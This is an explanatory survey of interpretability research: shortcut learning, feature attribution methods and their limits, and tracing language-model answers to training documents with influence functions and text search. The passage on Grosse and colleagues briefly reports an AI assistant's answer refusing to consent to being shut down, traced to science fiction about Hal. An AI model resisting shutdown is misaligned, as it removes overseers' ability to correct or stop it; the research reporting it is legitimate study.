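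Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, reproduced the mislabelled-image result and found that it applies to only some adversarial examples. They trained extra copies of a network from different random starting points. If a tiny change also affects the copies, it probably exploits a pattern in the data. If it fools only the original network, they call it an adversarial bug. Many of the smallest successful changes were bugs. After a random flip, crop, rotation or colour shift, the network returned to the correct label for 86% of bugs, whereas ordinary adversarial examples kept their false label 95% of the time.

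### Sentence patterns in language models

Altered inputs can expose similar behaviour in language models. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) studied syntactic templates, which are sequences of parts of speech. "Where is Paris located?", for example, consists of an adverb, a verb, a proper noun and a past participle. A model correctly answered "France" to this question, but gave the same answer to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", which is nonsense with a similar structure. Shaib and colleagues suspected that models learn to associate certain templates with certain subject areas.

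They built a training set of 21,606 examples from facts in Wikipedia, with one template for each kind of fact, such as a place's country or a work's genre. They used it to fine-tune open OLMo-2 language models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters. They then tested each fact with its own template and with templates from other subject areas. The table gives the accuracy of the instruction-tuned 13-billion-parameter model, with examples from the template for countries.

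| Version | Example | Own template | Another area's template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Synonyms | "is broadly accepted to have a significant connection to" | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Antonyms | "is specifically perceived to lack a superficial detachment with" | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Random words | "operates bleakly frozen to squeeze every purple happiness under" | 0.13 | 0.24 |
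| Paraphrase | "One would be correct to state that a fundamental association exists between" | 0.84 | 0.50 |

The large drop in the first two rows shows that the model had associated each kind of sentence with a kind of fact. The smaller models showed the same drop. One model correctly completed a sentence about Catalonia with "Spain" but produced "province" when the template came from a different kind of fact.

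This is only limited evidence about syntax. The sentences deliberately omit which fact is wanted, so their form was one of the few clues available during training, and it was reasonable for the model to use it. The version with random words keeps the parts of speech, yet accuracy was only 0.13, so the parts of speech alone are not enough to trigger the answer, and the "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" example isn't typical. The antonyms aren't a clean test either, because to "lack a superficial detachment" is arguably to be attached.

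Shaib and colleagues also tested released models, using prompts from FlanV2, a collection of tasks written with fixed templates. One task was to judge the sentiment of tweets. They counted a template as in-domain for an example if the model answered that example correctly with the template's original wording, and as cross-domain otherwise. They then replaced some of the words with synonyms. OLMo-2-7B, which had been trained on this data, had an accuracy of 0.85 in-domain and 0.48 cross-domain, compared with 0.69 and 0.36 for GPT-4o.

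Some of this gap follows from the sorting, since a model that gets a question wrong will often get it wrong again after a change of synonyms, whether or not it associates templates with subject areas. Shaib and colleagues call the results for GPT-4o and Llama-4-Maverick speculative, because they couldn't confirm that these models had been trained on FlanV2. On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, Llama-4-Maverick's accuracy fell only from 0.84 to 0.81, which they interpret as a sign of memorised answers.

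## The horse photographs with a source tag: scoring the parts of an input

Attribution methods give every part of an input, such as a pixel or a word, a score for how much it contributed to one output. For images, researchers usually display the scores as a heatmap. High scores in an odd place can point to a shortcut that nobody had thought of, whereas tests with altered photographs require researchers to suspect a pattern in advance.

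### A tag in the corner of the picture

The best-known case involves PASCAL VOC 2007, a dataset of 9,963 photographs that researchers had used for years to compare image classifiers. *Unmasking Clever Hans predictors and assessing what machines really learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) examined two classifiers for the dataset's 20 categories, a neural network and an older, non-neural design called a Fisher-vector classifier. The Fisher-vector classifier describes many small patches of an image by the directions of their edges, combines the descriptions into one long vector, and takes a weighted sum of that vector's entries.

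The two classifiers recognized horses about equally well. Average precision, which measures how consistently a classifier ranks pictures with a horse above pictures without one, was 80.45% for the Fisher-vector classifier and 81.60% for the network. In the heatmaps, however, the network's high scores fell on the horse and rider, while most of the Fisher-vector classifier's high scores fell on the lower left corner, where a small tag gave the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag.

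A heatmap like this gives only a hypothesis about what a classifier relies on, so Lapuschkin and colleagues tested it by editing the pictures. When they removed the tag from a horse picture, the Fisher-vector classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the network's output hardly changed. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car, the Fisher-vector classifier labelled it "horse".

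Lapuschkin and colleagues also compared horse pictures with and without the tag. The Fisher-vector classifier found horses in a considerably larger share of the tagged pictures than of the untagged ones, while the network did about equally well on both. But four-fifths of the horse pictures had no tag, so the tag can't account for all of the classifier's success. Many of the untagged pictures came from riding competitions, and in those the high scores often fell on the hurdles.

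This kind of behaviour is called the Clever Hans effect, after a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unintended cues from its handler. *Unmasking the Clever Hans effect in AI models* (Pathak, Gupta and Jain, 2026) lists similar shortcuts from many fields, such as rulers in photographs of skin lesions. *Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015), which first reported the horse tag, also found that the Fisher-vector classifier recognised boats largely by the water below them, a less accidental pattern than the tag.

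### How relevance reaches a pixel

These heatmaps come from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach, Binder and colleagues introduced in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (2015). LRP starts with the classifier's output for one class, such as its score for "horse", and passes that number backwards through the layers until it reaches the pixels. Each neuron divides its relevance among the neurons that fed into it, in proportion to what they contributed:

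$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{k} z_{kj}}\, R_j, \qquad \sum_{p} R_p = f(x)$$

Here *z*ᵢⱼ is the contribution of neuron *i* to neuron *j*, normally *i*'s activation times the weight between them. Suppose neuron *j* has a relevance of 4 and received contributions of 3 and −1, which add up to 2. It passes back 4 × 3/2 = 6 and 4 × (−1)/2 = −2, which add up to its relevance of 4. The equation on the right is the conservation rule. Total relevance stays the same from layer to layer, so the pixel scores add up to the output.

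Bach and his co-authors point out that conservation alone doesn't make the scores meaningful, since giving every pixel an equal share of the output would also satisfy it. Strict conservation can also produce absurdly large scores. If a neuron has a score of 4 and its inputs contribute 3 and −2.9, their sum is only 0.1, and the neuron passes back 120 and −116. For Fisher vectors, *Analyzing Classifiers* therefore uses a version that adds a constant to the size of the denominator. This breaks conservation, but it did best in a test that removed the highest-scoring parts of each picture first.

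### Clustering the heatmaps

Someone still has to look at the heatmaps, and a few dozen may not include the revealing one. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed spectral relevance analysis (SpRAy), which groups similar heatmaps automatically. The program shrinks each heatmap to a small grid, for example 20 by 20, and links it to the heatmaps most similar to it. If *W* is the table of links and *D* a diagonal table with the number of links for each heatmap, the program computes the eigenvalues of a matrix based on

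$$L = D - W$$

The number of eigenvalues that are exactly zero equals the number of completely separate groups. In real data the groups usually overlap a little, so researchers look for several eigenvalues near zero followed by a jump.

The analysis found four groups among the Fisher-vector classifier's horse pictures: horse and rider, hurdles and other riding equipment, the tag in upright pictures, and the tag in wide ones. Clustering the photographs themselves did not separate out the tag, which covers very few pixels.

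The method also revealed a shortcut in the neural network, which had seemed to classify horses sensibly. The network accepts only square images, so the researchers had padded each photograph to a square by repeating its border pixels. In aeroplane pictures the border is usually sky, so the padding forms smooth blue bands. One group of aeroplane heatmaps had high scores on these bands. Lapuschkin and colleagues had previously inspected heatmaps for all 20 categories by eye without noticing this.

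The researchers tested the finding by filling the space around each picture in other ways. Random noise lowered the network's aeroplane score more than any other filling. In pictures without aeroplanes, bands of plain sky blue raised the score. Bands above and below the picture had a stronger effect than bands at the sides, which makes sense because a camera pointing at the sky leaves out the ground. The network did not depend mainly on the border to recognise aeroplanes, but in a system that watches the sky, its response to the border could cause many false alarms.

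### One small function and several sets of scores

LRP is one of many attribution methods, and the others can give different scores for the same output. A program that rates film reviews is enough to show why. It outputs 1 if a review contains "excellent", "superb" or both, and 0 if it contains neither:

$$f(x_1, x_2) = \min(1,\; x_1 + x_2)$$

Each *x* is 1 if its word is present and 0 if not. A review contains both words, so the input is (1, 1) and the output is 1. How much did each word contribute to that output?

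The gradient, ∂f/∂xᵢ, measures how fast the output changes when one input changes slightly. At (1, 1) the sum is 2, which is above the cap of 1, so a small change in either input has no effect and both scores are 0. Ablating one word at a time also gives 0 for each, because the other word is enough to keep the output at 1. These scores correctly describe what happens when one word changes and the other stays, but they are misleading as an explanation of why the review got a 1, since removing both words lowers the output to 0.

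Integrated Gradients avoids this problem by comparing the input with a baseline *x′*, which stands for the absence of information. It adds up the gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

$$\phi_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)\, d\alpha$$

With (0, 0) as the baseline, both inputs rise together from 0 to 1. The gradient for each is 1 until they reach 0.5, where their sum hits the cap, and 0 after that. The integral for each word, and therefore its score, is 0.5.

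Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a group's winnings among its members. Here the members are the *d* input features. If *v*(*S*) is the output when only the features in the set *S* are present, feature *i* gets its average effect over all the orders in which the features could be added:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\big]$$

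The example has two possible orders. In each, the first word raises the output from 0 to 1 and the second adds nothing. Each word comes first in one order, so each again gets 0.5.

Integrated Gradients and Shapley values are both complete, meaning their scores add up to the difference between the output for the input and the output for the baseline, so the scores depend on the baseline. Suppose *x*₁ and *x*₂ are the brightness of two pixels and the baseline is (0.5, 0), which is grey for the first pixel and black for the second.

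| Method | Scores with baseline (0, 0) | Scores with baseline (0.5, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Replacing one input with its baseline value | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/6 and 1/3 |
| Shapley values | 1/2 and 1/2 | 1/4 and 1/4 |

The output for the new baseline is already 0.5, so only 0.5 is left to divide between the inputs. On the straight line, the sum reaches the cap a third of the way along. *x*₂ moves twice as far as *x*₁, so Integrated Gradients gives it twice the score. Shapley values switch each input in a single step, and either step is enough to raise the output to 1, so they divide the credit equally. All of these numbers are calculated correctly, but the methods define a contribution differently, and nothing in the function itself determines which definition is right.

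SHAP is a widely used family of methods for estimating Shapley values. It commonly treats a feature as absent by replacing its value with values from other examples and averaging the outputs:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\big[f(x_S, X'_{\bar S})\big]$$

Another version draws the missing values only from examples that resemble the input on the features that are present. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, point out that the two versions agree only if the features are independent. Computing exact values requires the model's output for every subset of features, and 20 features have over a million subsets, so SHAP usually uses a sample of them.

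LIME fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs on altered copies *z* of the input, and uses its weights as scores:

$$\min_{w,\,b}\; \sum_{z} \pi_x(z)\,\big(f(z) - w\cdot z - b\big)^2 + \lambda \lVert w\rVert^2$$

The function π gives more weight to copies closer to the original, and λ keeps the word weights small. In the film-review example there are four possible copies. The output is 0 for the copy with neither word and 1 for the other three. If π is the same for all four copies and λ is 0, each word gets a weight of 0.5. If π is 0 for the copy with neither word, the remaining outputs are all 1 and both words get a weight of 0. LIME can therefore match Shapley values or the gradient, depending on how large a neighbourhood the researcher chooses.

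Grad-CAM is a method for convolutional networks. Their last convolutional layer produces a stack of small maps, each showing where in the image some learned feature is active. Grad-CAM averages the gradient of the class score over each map *A*ᵏ and uses the average as that map's weight:

$$a_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{u,v}\frac{\partial f_c}{\partial A^k_{uv}}, \qquad H = \max\Big(0,\; \sum_k a_k A^k\Big)$$

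*Z* is the number of positions in a map. *H* is a coarse heatmap, which the program enlarges to the size of the image. The heatmap doesn't show evidence against the class because the formula sets negative values to zero.

These differences matter in practice. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

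### Chest X-rays and heart traces

Doctors would like to know whether a network that detects a disease is using signs of that disease. *SHORTKIT-ML* lists several known shortcuts in medical imaging, which are features a network can use instead. One is the chest drain, a tube that doctors insert to treat a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung. A network that learns to detect the tube rather than the condition would be least useful for patients who haven't been treated yet. In another dataset, the scanner's identity alone was enough to predict the hip-fracture labels perfectly.

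Cedro and Chlebus (2026), in *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality*, checked whether attribution scores fall on the diseased area. They trained 11 networks and applied five attribution methods. One of their three datasets has 12,047 chest X-rays for detecting pneumothorax, with the affected area marked in 2,669 of them. One measure was the share of the positive scores that fell inside the marked area. In some cases a network predicted well while almost none of its positive scores fell there. Larger networks did not consistently do better.

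The marked area covers only 1.4% of the image on average, so scores spread evenly over the picture would put about 1.4% of their total inside it. A result near zero could mean either that the network uses a shortcut such as the drain or that the attribution method failed to locate what the network uses, and we can't tell from the heatmap which is true.

Editing the images gives more direct evidence, as it did with the horses. *RoentMod* describes a program that adds signs of one disease to a normal chest X-ray. When its developers tested existing networks on these edited images, the predicted probabilities of other diseases also rose. This suggests that the networks had learned which diseases tend to occur together, although the program could also have added more than its developers intended.

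*Signal or noise?* measures how stable the scores are across networks that classify electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity). The networks were trained on the same data from different random starting points. All of them performed well, but the average correlation between their attribution maps was only 0.52. For normal heart rhythm, which should depend on only a few parts of the recording, it was 0.57.

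Some of this instability may be unavoidable. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are correlated, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. If two measurements nearly always agree, one network may learn to use the first and an equally accurate network the second. A faithful ranking then has to differ between the networks, so using the same ranking for both means misdescribing one of them or leaving the two measurements tied. Researchers should therefore not draw conclusions about the disease from a single network's heatmaps.

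Even a perfectly faithful score can mislead people about the data. Suppose that a lesion and a shorter exposure both make one area of an X-ray brighter, while a blank corner of the film shows the effect of exposure alone. The best classifier subtracts the corner's brightness from the area's. It therefore uses the corner, even though the corner has no statistical connection with the disease. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor. According to *Explainable AI needs formalization*, the gradient, LRP, Integrated Gradients, SHAP and LIME all give suppressors non-zero scores. A doctor who saw the corner highlighted might wrongly conclude that it showed a sign of disease.

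Sometimes a task is so implausible that a network's success at it is a warning. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* describes how Hill and colleagues trained a network to predict from knee X-rays which patients avoid eating refried beans, with moderate accuracy. Beans leave no visible trace in a knee, so the network presumably used something else correlated with diet, such as signs of which clinic had taken the X-ray. The heatmaps still highlighted parts of the image, and a similar heatmap for a real disease might have looked convincing.

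### Removing the highest-scoring pixels

If the scores are right, removing the highest-scoring pixels should lower the output quickly. In the deletion test, researchers replace pixels with a baseline value such as black, starting with the highest scores, and record the output after each step. *Analyzing Classifiers* summarises the result as the average drop over *I* steps:

$$A = \frac{1}{I}\sum_{i=1}^{I}\big(f(x) - f(x^{(i)})\big)$$

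Here *x*⁽ⁱ⁾ is the picture after *i* removals, and a larger *A* is better. Removing parts in the order of their LRP scores lowered the Fisher-vector classifier's output faster than removing them in random order. The insertion test instead starts with a picture made entirely of baseline values, restores the highest-scoring pixels first, and measures how quickly the output rises.

Both tests depend on a baseline, as many of the methods do. In *Back to the Baseline*, Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024) ran the deletion test on more than 15 attribution methods, using a standard ResNet50 and over 2,000 ImageNet photographs. The ranking of the methods changed considerably depending on whether noise, a constant or a local average replaced the deleted pixels. A researcher could therefore make a favoured method look good by choosing a suitable baseline.

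Picard and colleagues proved that the way a test alters the inputs can change which explanation method scores best, even for a linear model, f(x) = w·x + b. If the weights are 2 and 1 and the inputs are 1 and 3, setting an input to zero changes the output by its weight times its value, which is 2 for the first input and 3 for the second. This test therefore favours methods that multiply the gradient by the input, as Integrated Gradients does with a zero baseline. Adding random noise between 0 and 1 instead changes the output by half the weight on average, which is 1 for the first input and 0.5 for the second. The plain gradient then does best because it also ranks the first input higher.

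Rankings from the insertion test were more stable because about 80% of the insertion score came from steps at which the picture was still mostly baseline and looked nothing like the network's training images. This is a problem because the test may mainly reward whichever method makes the picture look normal soonest. None of the usual baselines solved it, since those that removed more information also produced stranger pictures. Picard and colleagues then designed a baseline for each network by generating an image that produces almost no activation in the network's second-to-last layer. This baseline better balanced removing information with keeping pictures normal.

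When the highest-scoring pixels are blacked out, the network's output may fall because information was lost or because the black squares are unfamiliar to the network. Retraining can separate these causes. Researchers black out the highest-scoring pixels in all training and test images, train a new network on the altered images, and measure its accuracy. Since the new network was trained on images with black squares, the squares themselves should no longer disrupt its output.

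However, retraining tests the data more than the original network. If someone removed the tags from all the horse pictures, a new Fisher-vector classifier might learn to rely more on hurdles and do nearly as well. That wouldn't mean the original classifier hadn't used the tags. A separate check is to replace the network's weights with random ones and see whether the heatmap changes at all.

### What the impossibility theorem rules out

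*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that attribution scores can be an unreliable guide to how a network's output would change if its input changed. Suppose a bank's network estimates the chance that a customer will repay a loan, and the customer's income has a positive score. A user who concludes from this score that a slightly higher income would raise the estimate may do no better than by guessing.

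The theorem applies to methods that are complete and linear, including SHAP and Integrated Gradients. Linear here means that when a network adds up a separate function of each feature, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function. The theorem also assumes that the baseline lies at least partly outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about, and that the set of possible networks is rich enough to combine any behaviour of interest inside the neighbourhood with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Ordinary neural networks of reasonable size meet this second condition.

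For a function f of one feature, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, completeness forces the score to equal f(1) − f(0). Suppose one function rises steadily from 0 to 1, and another rises from 0 to 2 at the halfway point and then falls to 1. Both get a score of 1, but near the input the first function is rising and the second is falling. A user who wants to know the slope at the input can't get it from the score, which depends only on the function's values at the two end points.

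Now consider any rule that uses only the scores to decide whether the output is rising or falling. Let *p* be the rule's lowest probability of being right among all the networks whose output is rising, and *q* the lowest among all those whose output is falling. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that

$$p + q \le 1$$

A coin toss already reaches this limit, with 0.5 for each. The same holds for whether the output responds to a feature at all, which someone looking for a shortcut wants to know.

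This result concerns the worst case, and the methods might work better on the networks that training produces. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five of tabular data and three of images. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost all the tests. The gradient and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but on images every method was close to guessing. The image tests were demanding, though, because they concerned slight changes to single pixels, whereas removing a source tag is a large change to many pixels.

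The theorem also leaves room for narrower questions. For a small enough change in one feature, the gradient gives the right answer by definition. For larger changes, the user can run the network on altered inputs and look at what happens. If the output can't change faster than *L* times the change in the feature, then *n* random trials within a distance δ detect an effect of size ε with a probability of at least

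$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n$$

With *L* = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five trials are enough for a probability of 92%. The number of runs needed rises steeply when several features change together. Bilodeau and colleagues estimate about 20,000 for ten pixels of a watermark, which is still feasible for many networks. The theorem would have applied to Lapuschkin and colleagues if they had stopped at the heatmap, but they did something similar to these trials on a smaller scale when they removed the tag, so it doesn't undermine their conclusion about the horses.

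Another response is to score groups of features instead of individual ones. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) argues that individual scores fail even for very simple functions when the features in a group are correlated, and proves that group scores can avoid this problem.

### Words in a prompt

For a language model, the parts of the input are the tokens in the prompt, and the output can be the logit of the next token or the log-probability of a whole answer. Choosing a baseline is again a problem, because text has no obvious equivalent of a black pixel. Deleting a word can leave an ungrammatical sentence, and replacing it with a neutral token can produce text unlike anything in the training data.

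Attention weights can misstate how much each token contributes, though they are easy to obtain because the model already computes them. The head multiplies each weight by a value vector, so a token with a weight of 0.9 and a value vector of length 0.1 contributes a vector of length 0.09, while a token with a weight of 0.1 and a value vector of length 5 contributes one of length 0.5. After the first layer, a position can also carry information from other tokens, so a head that draws heavily on "cabinet" in "The keys to the cabinet" could be picking up the plural of "keys". A weight near zero is more informative, because it means this head took almost nothing directly from that position.

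A score for each token also hides what the tokens do together. Suppose a model rates the sentiment of a phrase as 0 for "not" alone, −1 for "bad" alone, and +0.5 for "not bad". The Shapley values are 0.75 for "not" and −0.25 for "bad". They add up correctly, but "not" isn't a positive word. An interaction score describes the phrase better:

$$I_{12} = v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{1\}) - v(\{2\}) + v(\varnothing)$$

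For "not bad" it is 0.5 − 0 + 1 + 0 = 1.5, so the two words together are far more positive than the sum of their separate effects. For "excellent" and "superb" in the film review it is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1, because either word makes the other redundant.

Interactions between words are hard to score because there are so many combinations. A prompt of 1,000 tokens has 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three. SPEX and ProxySPEX, two methods from 2025, make the search manageable by assuming that only a few interactions are large. They mask many combinations of words, record the model's outputs, and look for a small set of interactions that reproduces those outputs. ProxySPEX also assumes that when several words interact strongly, smaller groups of the same words usually do too, which reduces the number of times the model has to run. The results still depend on how the researcher masks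 a word, and a short list of interactions can reproduce a model's outputs without describing how the model computed them.

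## Tracing a language model's answers to its training documents

The question "How tall is Mount Everest?" doesn't contain the answer, so scoring the words of the prompt can't explain where a chatbot's answer came from. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, 2024) looked for the sources of a model's answers in its training documents. They compared factual answers like this one with worked solutions to math problems. A model could solve (7 − 4) × 7 by recalling a text that contains the solution, or by applying a method learned from many texts that use other numbers.

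Ruis and colleagues studied two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 math questions, writing out its steps for the math. Both models calculated the slope of a line through two points. The smaller one also did two-step arithmetic, and the larger one also solved linear equations. For every answer, the researchers ranked the same 5 million pretraining documents, about 2.5 billion tokens, by their estimated influence on the answer's probability.

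### Giving one example a little more weight

The direct way to measure a document's influence is to remove it, retrain the model and compare the answers. Doing this for each of 5 million documents is infeasible, so researchers estimate the result with influence functions, an older statistical technique that Koh and Liang brought to deep learning in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (2017).

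Suppose training has found the weights θ̂ that minimise the average loss *J* over *n* examples. Now give one example *z* a small extra weight ε. The best weights shift to

$$\theta(\varepsilon) = \underset{\theta}{\arg\min}\; \big[J(\theta) + \varepsilon L(z,\theta)\big]$$

At a minimum the gradient is zero, so

$$\nabla J(\theta(\varepsilon)) + \varepsilon\, \nabla L(z, \theta(\varepsilon)) = 0$$

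Differentiating this with respect to ε, and then setting ε to 0, gives

$$H\,\frac{d\theta}{d\varepsilon} + \nabla L(z,\hat\theta) = 0, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \frac{d\theta}{d\varepsilon} = -H^{-1}\nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

The gradient ∇*L* describes how the example pushes on the weights. *H*, the Hessian, is the table of second derivatives of *J*. It describes how sharply the average loss rises when the weights move, and so how strongly the data as a whole resist the push. For the effect on one output *f*, such as the log-probability of an answer, the chain rule adds the gradient of *f*:

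$$\mathcal{I}_f(z) = -\nabla f(\hat\theta)^{\top} H^{-1}\, \nabla L(z,\hat\theta)$$

Each example already has a weight of 1/*n* in the average, so removing it means setting ε to −1/*n*.

A simple example is a model with one parameter, θ, fitted to the numbers 1, 2 and 9. With the loss ½(θ − z)² for each number z, the best θ is their mean, 4. For the number 9, the gradient is 4 − 9 = −5 and *H* is 1, so the influence is 5. Removing the 9 corresponds to ε = −1/3, so the predicted change in θ is −5/3, or about −1.67. But the mean of 1 and 2 is 1.5, so the true change is −2.5.

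The prediction falls short because it uses the Hessian of the full data. Taking away one number in three also takes away a third of the resistance, and the estimate moves further than the formula expects. For a mean $\bar z$ of *n* numbers, the two changes are

$$\text{approximate: } \frac{\bar z - z}{n} \qquad\qquad \text{exact: } \frac{\bar z - z}{n-1}$$

The approximation is therefore two-thirds of the true change when there are three numbers and 99.9% of it when there are a thousand, because each of a thousand numbers accounts for very little of the total resistance.

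### From one parameter to billions

The Hessian of a model with 7 billion parameters has about 49 billion billion entries, so it is far too large to store or invert. The derivation also assumes that training reached a single lowest point of the loss, but engineers usually stop training a language model well before that.

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) made the calculation feasible for models with up to 52 billion parameters. Its approximation, EK-FAC, treats the layers as independent. For each layer, it approximates the Hessian from two small tables, one describing how the layer's inputs vary together and the other how the gradients at its outputs vary together. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the two tables have two million entries in total, while the full Hessian has a trillion. EK-FAC then corrects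 the estimated curvature in each direction, and a small added constant prevents division by numbers close to zero. Ruis and colleagues also used this method.

One answer Grosse and colleagues traced was an AI assistant's refusal to consent to being shut down. In a model with 810 million parameters, the most influential passages shared words with the answer, such as "continue" and "existing", but had little to do with its meaning. In the 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential passage was a piece of science fiction in which a computer called Hal pleads with the crew to stay. Larger models generally had more abstract matches. Oddly, though, a passage had much influence only if the words related to the prompt came before those related to the answer. For example, "the capital of France is Paris" would influence the answer "Paris" far more than "Paris is the capital of France" would.

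Other methods compress the gradients. *TRAK* (2023) multiplies each gradient by a random matrix, which produces a much shorter vector. This roughly preserves the dot products between gradients, so the short vectors can replace the long ones. In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) developed this into a method called TrackStar, which also scales every vector to the same length because long, irrelevant passages otherwise tend to rank high. They applied it to an 8-billion-parameter model and all 365 million passages of its training corpus, storing 65,536 numbers per passage. The stored vectors take up 87 terabytes, but a new question needs no further pass over the training data.

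### The answer or the method

Ruis and colleagues found the answer among the 500 documents they ranked highest for 55% of the factual questions put to the 7-billion-parameter model and 30% of those put to the larger one. For the mathematical questions, the figures were 7.4% and zero.

The top documents for mathematics questions tended to show a procedure instead. For 16 of the 20 slope questions in the smaller model, and all 20 in the larger one, the top 100 documents included at least one that calculated a slope in code or equations. One was a JavaScript function containing the line (y2 − y1) / (x2 − x1). Code was heavily overrepresented among the influential documents for mathematics questions in general.

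Ruis and colleagues also compared pairs of questions by correlating the scores that all 5 million documents received for each. Documents that raised the probability of the answer to one slope question tended to do the same for other slope questions, while the scores for two factual questions were mostly unrelated. Because similar wording could also produce this correlation, they repeated the analysis with questions that looked like the mathematical ones but gave the answer in the prompt, and the correlation mostly disappeared. They still attribute part of the original correlation to the way the models format their steps.

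The difference in how often the answer turned up is weaker evidence than it seems, because an answer missing from the sample can't rank highly. Many web pages give the height of Mount Everest, but very few contain the sum (7 − 4) × 7 = 21. When Ruis and colleagues searched part of their sample, they found the full answer to only 1 of 20 arithmetic questions. They found answers to single steps for 13 of the 20, in documents outside the top 500, but only three such steps for slopes and equations. The claim that the models use a shared procedure is therefore better supported than the claim that they don't recall solutions.

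The 5 million documents were also only a sample of the training data, so it could be missing a few rare but decisive documents. Ruis and colleagues consider this unlikely, partly because a model would hardly need rare documents to subtract and multiply small numbers.

### Searching for the exact words

A much simpler way to connect an answer with the training data is to search the data for the answer's wording. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) built OLMoTrace, which does this for the open OLMo models, whose training data are public. It searches 4.6 trillion tokens for the largest of these models and takes about 4.5 seconds for an average response.

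OLMoTrace searches quickly because its index lists every position in the training text, sorted like a dictionary by the tokens that follow. It finds a phrase's place among 4.6 trillion entries by halving the list about 42 times, and the neighbouring entries show how much of the phrase occurs word for word. OLMoTrace looks up the text starting at each position in the response and discards any match that lies inside a longer one. It then estimates how probable each remaining match is from how common its individual tokens are, and keeps the least probable, about one for every twenty tokens in the response. It displays up to ten documents for each match it keeps.

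When a model wrote "The space needle was built for the 1962 World Fair", the tool found the same words in the model's training data. A user can open the source page to check the claim. But Liu and colleagues warn that a match doesn't show that the document caused the output. A model may produce a common phrase because the phrase appears in thousands of texts, as a model based on n-gram counts would, so removing the displayed document might not change the output.

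Exact search also misses documents that influenced an answer but share no wording with it. For example, the JavaScript slope function has no sentence in common with a worked answer about the points (93, 28) and (74, 47). The search can also miss copied text that someone has edited. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that renaming the variables in a piece of code leaves only short matches that many documents share, so the true source no longer ranks first.

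### Training again without the top documents

Influence scores, unlike text matches, imply that removing high-scoring documents and retraining the model would change its answers, which researchers can test. Ruis and colleagues did so on a small scale. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on 8,000 reading-comprehension examples, then fine-tuned the original model again without 2,000 of them, repeating this five times for each way of choosing which examples to remove. Accuracy was 57% after removing random examples and 38% after removing the most influential ones. Removing the examples ranked highest by a simpler score that leaves out the Hessian had nearly as large an effect, with accuracy at 43%.

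This shows that the method can find examples that matter in fine-tuning. It supports the ranking of pretraining documents only indirectly, because nobody has pretrained Command R again without the top-ranked documents. The compute required is an obstacle, since Dai and colleagues used about 5,700 GPU-hours to retrain much smaller models.

Koh and Liang's original estimates closely matched the results of retraining for a simple classifier of handwritten digits. But *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile* (2020) found the estimates fairly accurate in shallow networks and often wrong in deep, wide ones. Basu, You and Feizi (2019), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, pointed out that removing many examples at once can change the weights too much for a formula based on tiny changes. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work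 on Large Language Models?*, reported poor results on most of the tasks they tried, and argued that a change in a model's weights need not correspond to a change in its behaviour.

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, explain much of the mismatch. In a large network, the usual formula estimates how the finished network would shift if one example gained or lost weight while a penalty kept the network's weights and outputs close to their present values. It doesn't estimate what would happen if training started over. Grosse and colleagues tested how well EK-FAC estimates the shift under this penalty, and they expect that shift to miss larger reorganisations during training, such as the formation of complex circuits.

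Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, don't have to assume that training reached a minimum, because they differentiate through every step of the training run. According to *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026), this method predicts the effect of removing training data nearly perfectly. But it needs a forward and a backward pass through all of training for each output it explains, so explaining the 80 answers from one Command R model would take 80 of each.

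### Comparison with word matching

BM25, a standard search-engine formula, ranks documents by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight. It uses no information about the model, yet in one test in *DATE-LM* (2025), a benchmark for tracing methods, its top 50 results included 78% of the passages stating a given fact, compared with 13% for EK-FAC.

Text that states a fact is not necessarily text that affected the model. Chang and colleagues measured both properties, using 5,415 facts and 19.6 million sentences from Wikipedia. To estimate a sentence's effect, they trained the finished model on it for one more step and recorded the change in the probability of the right answer.

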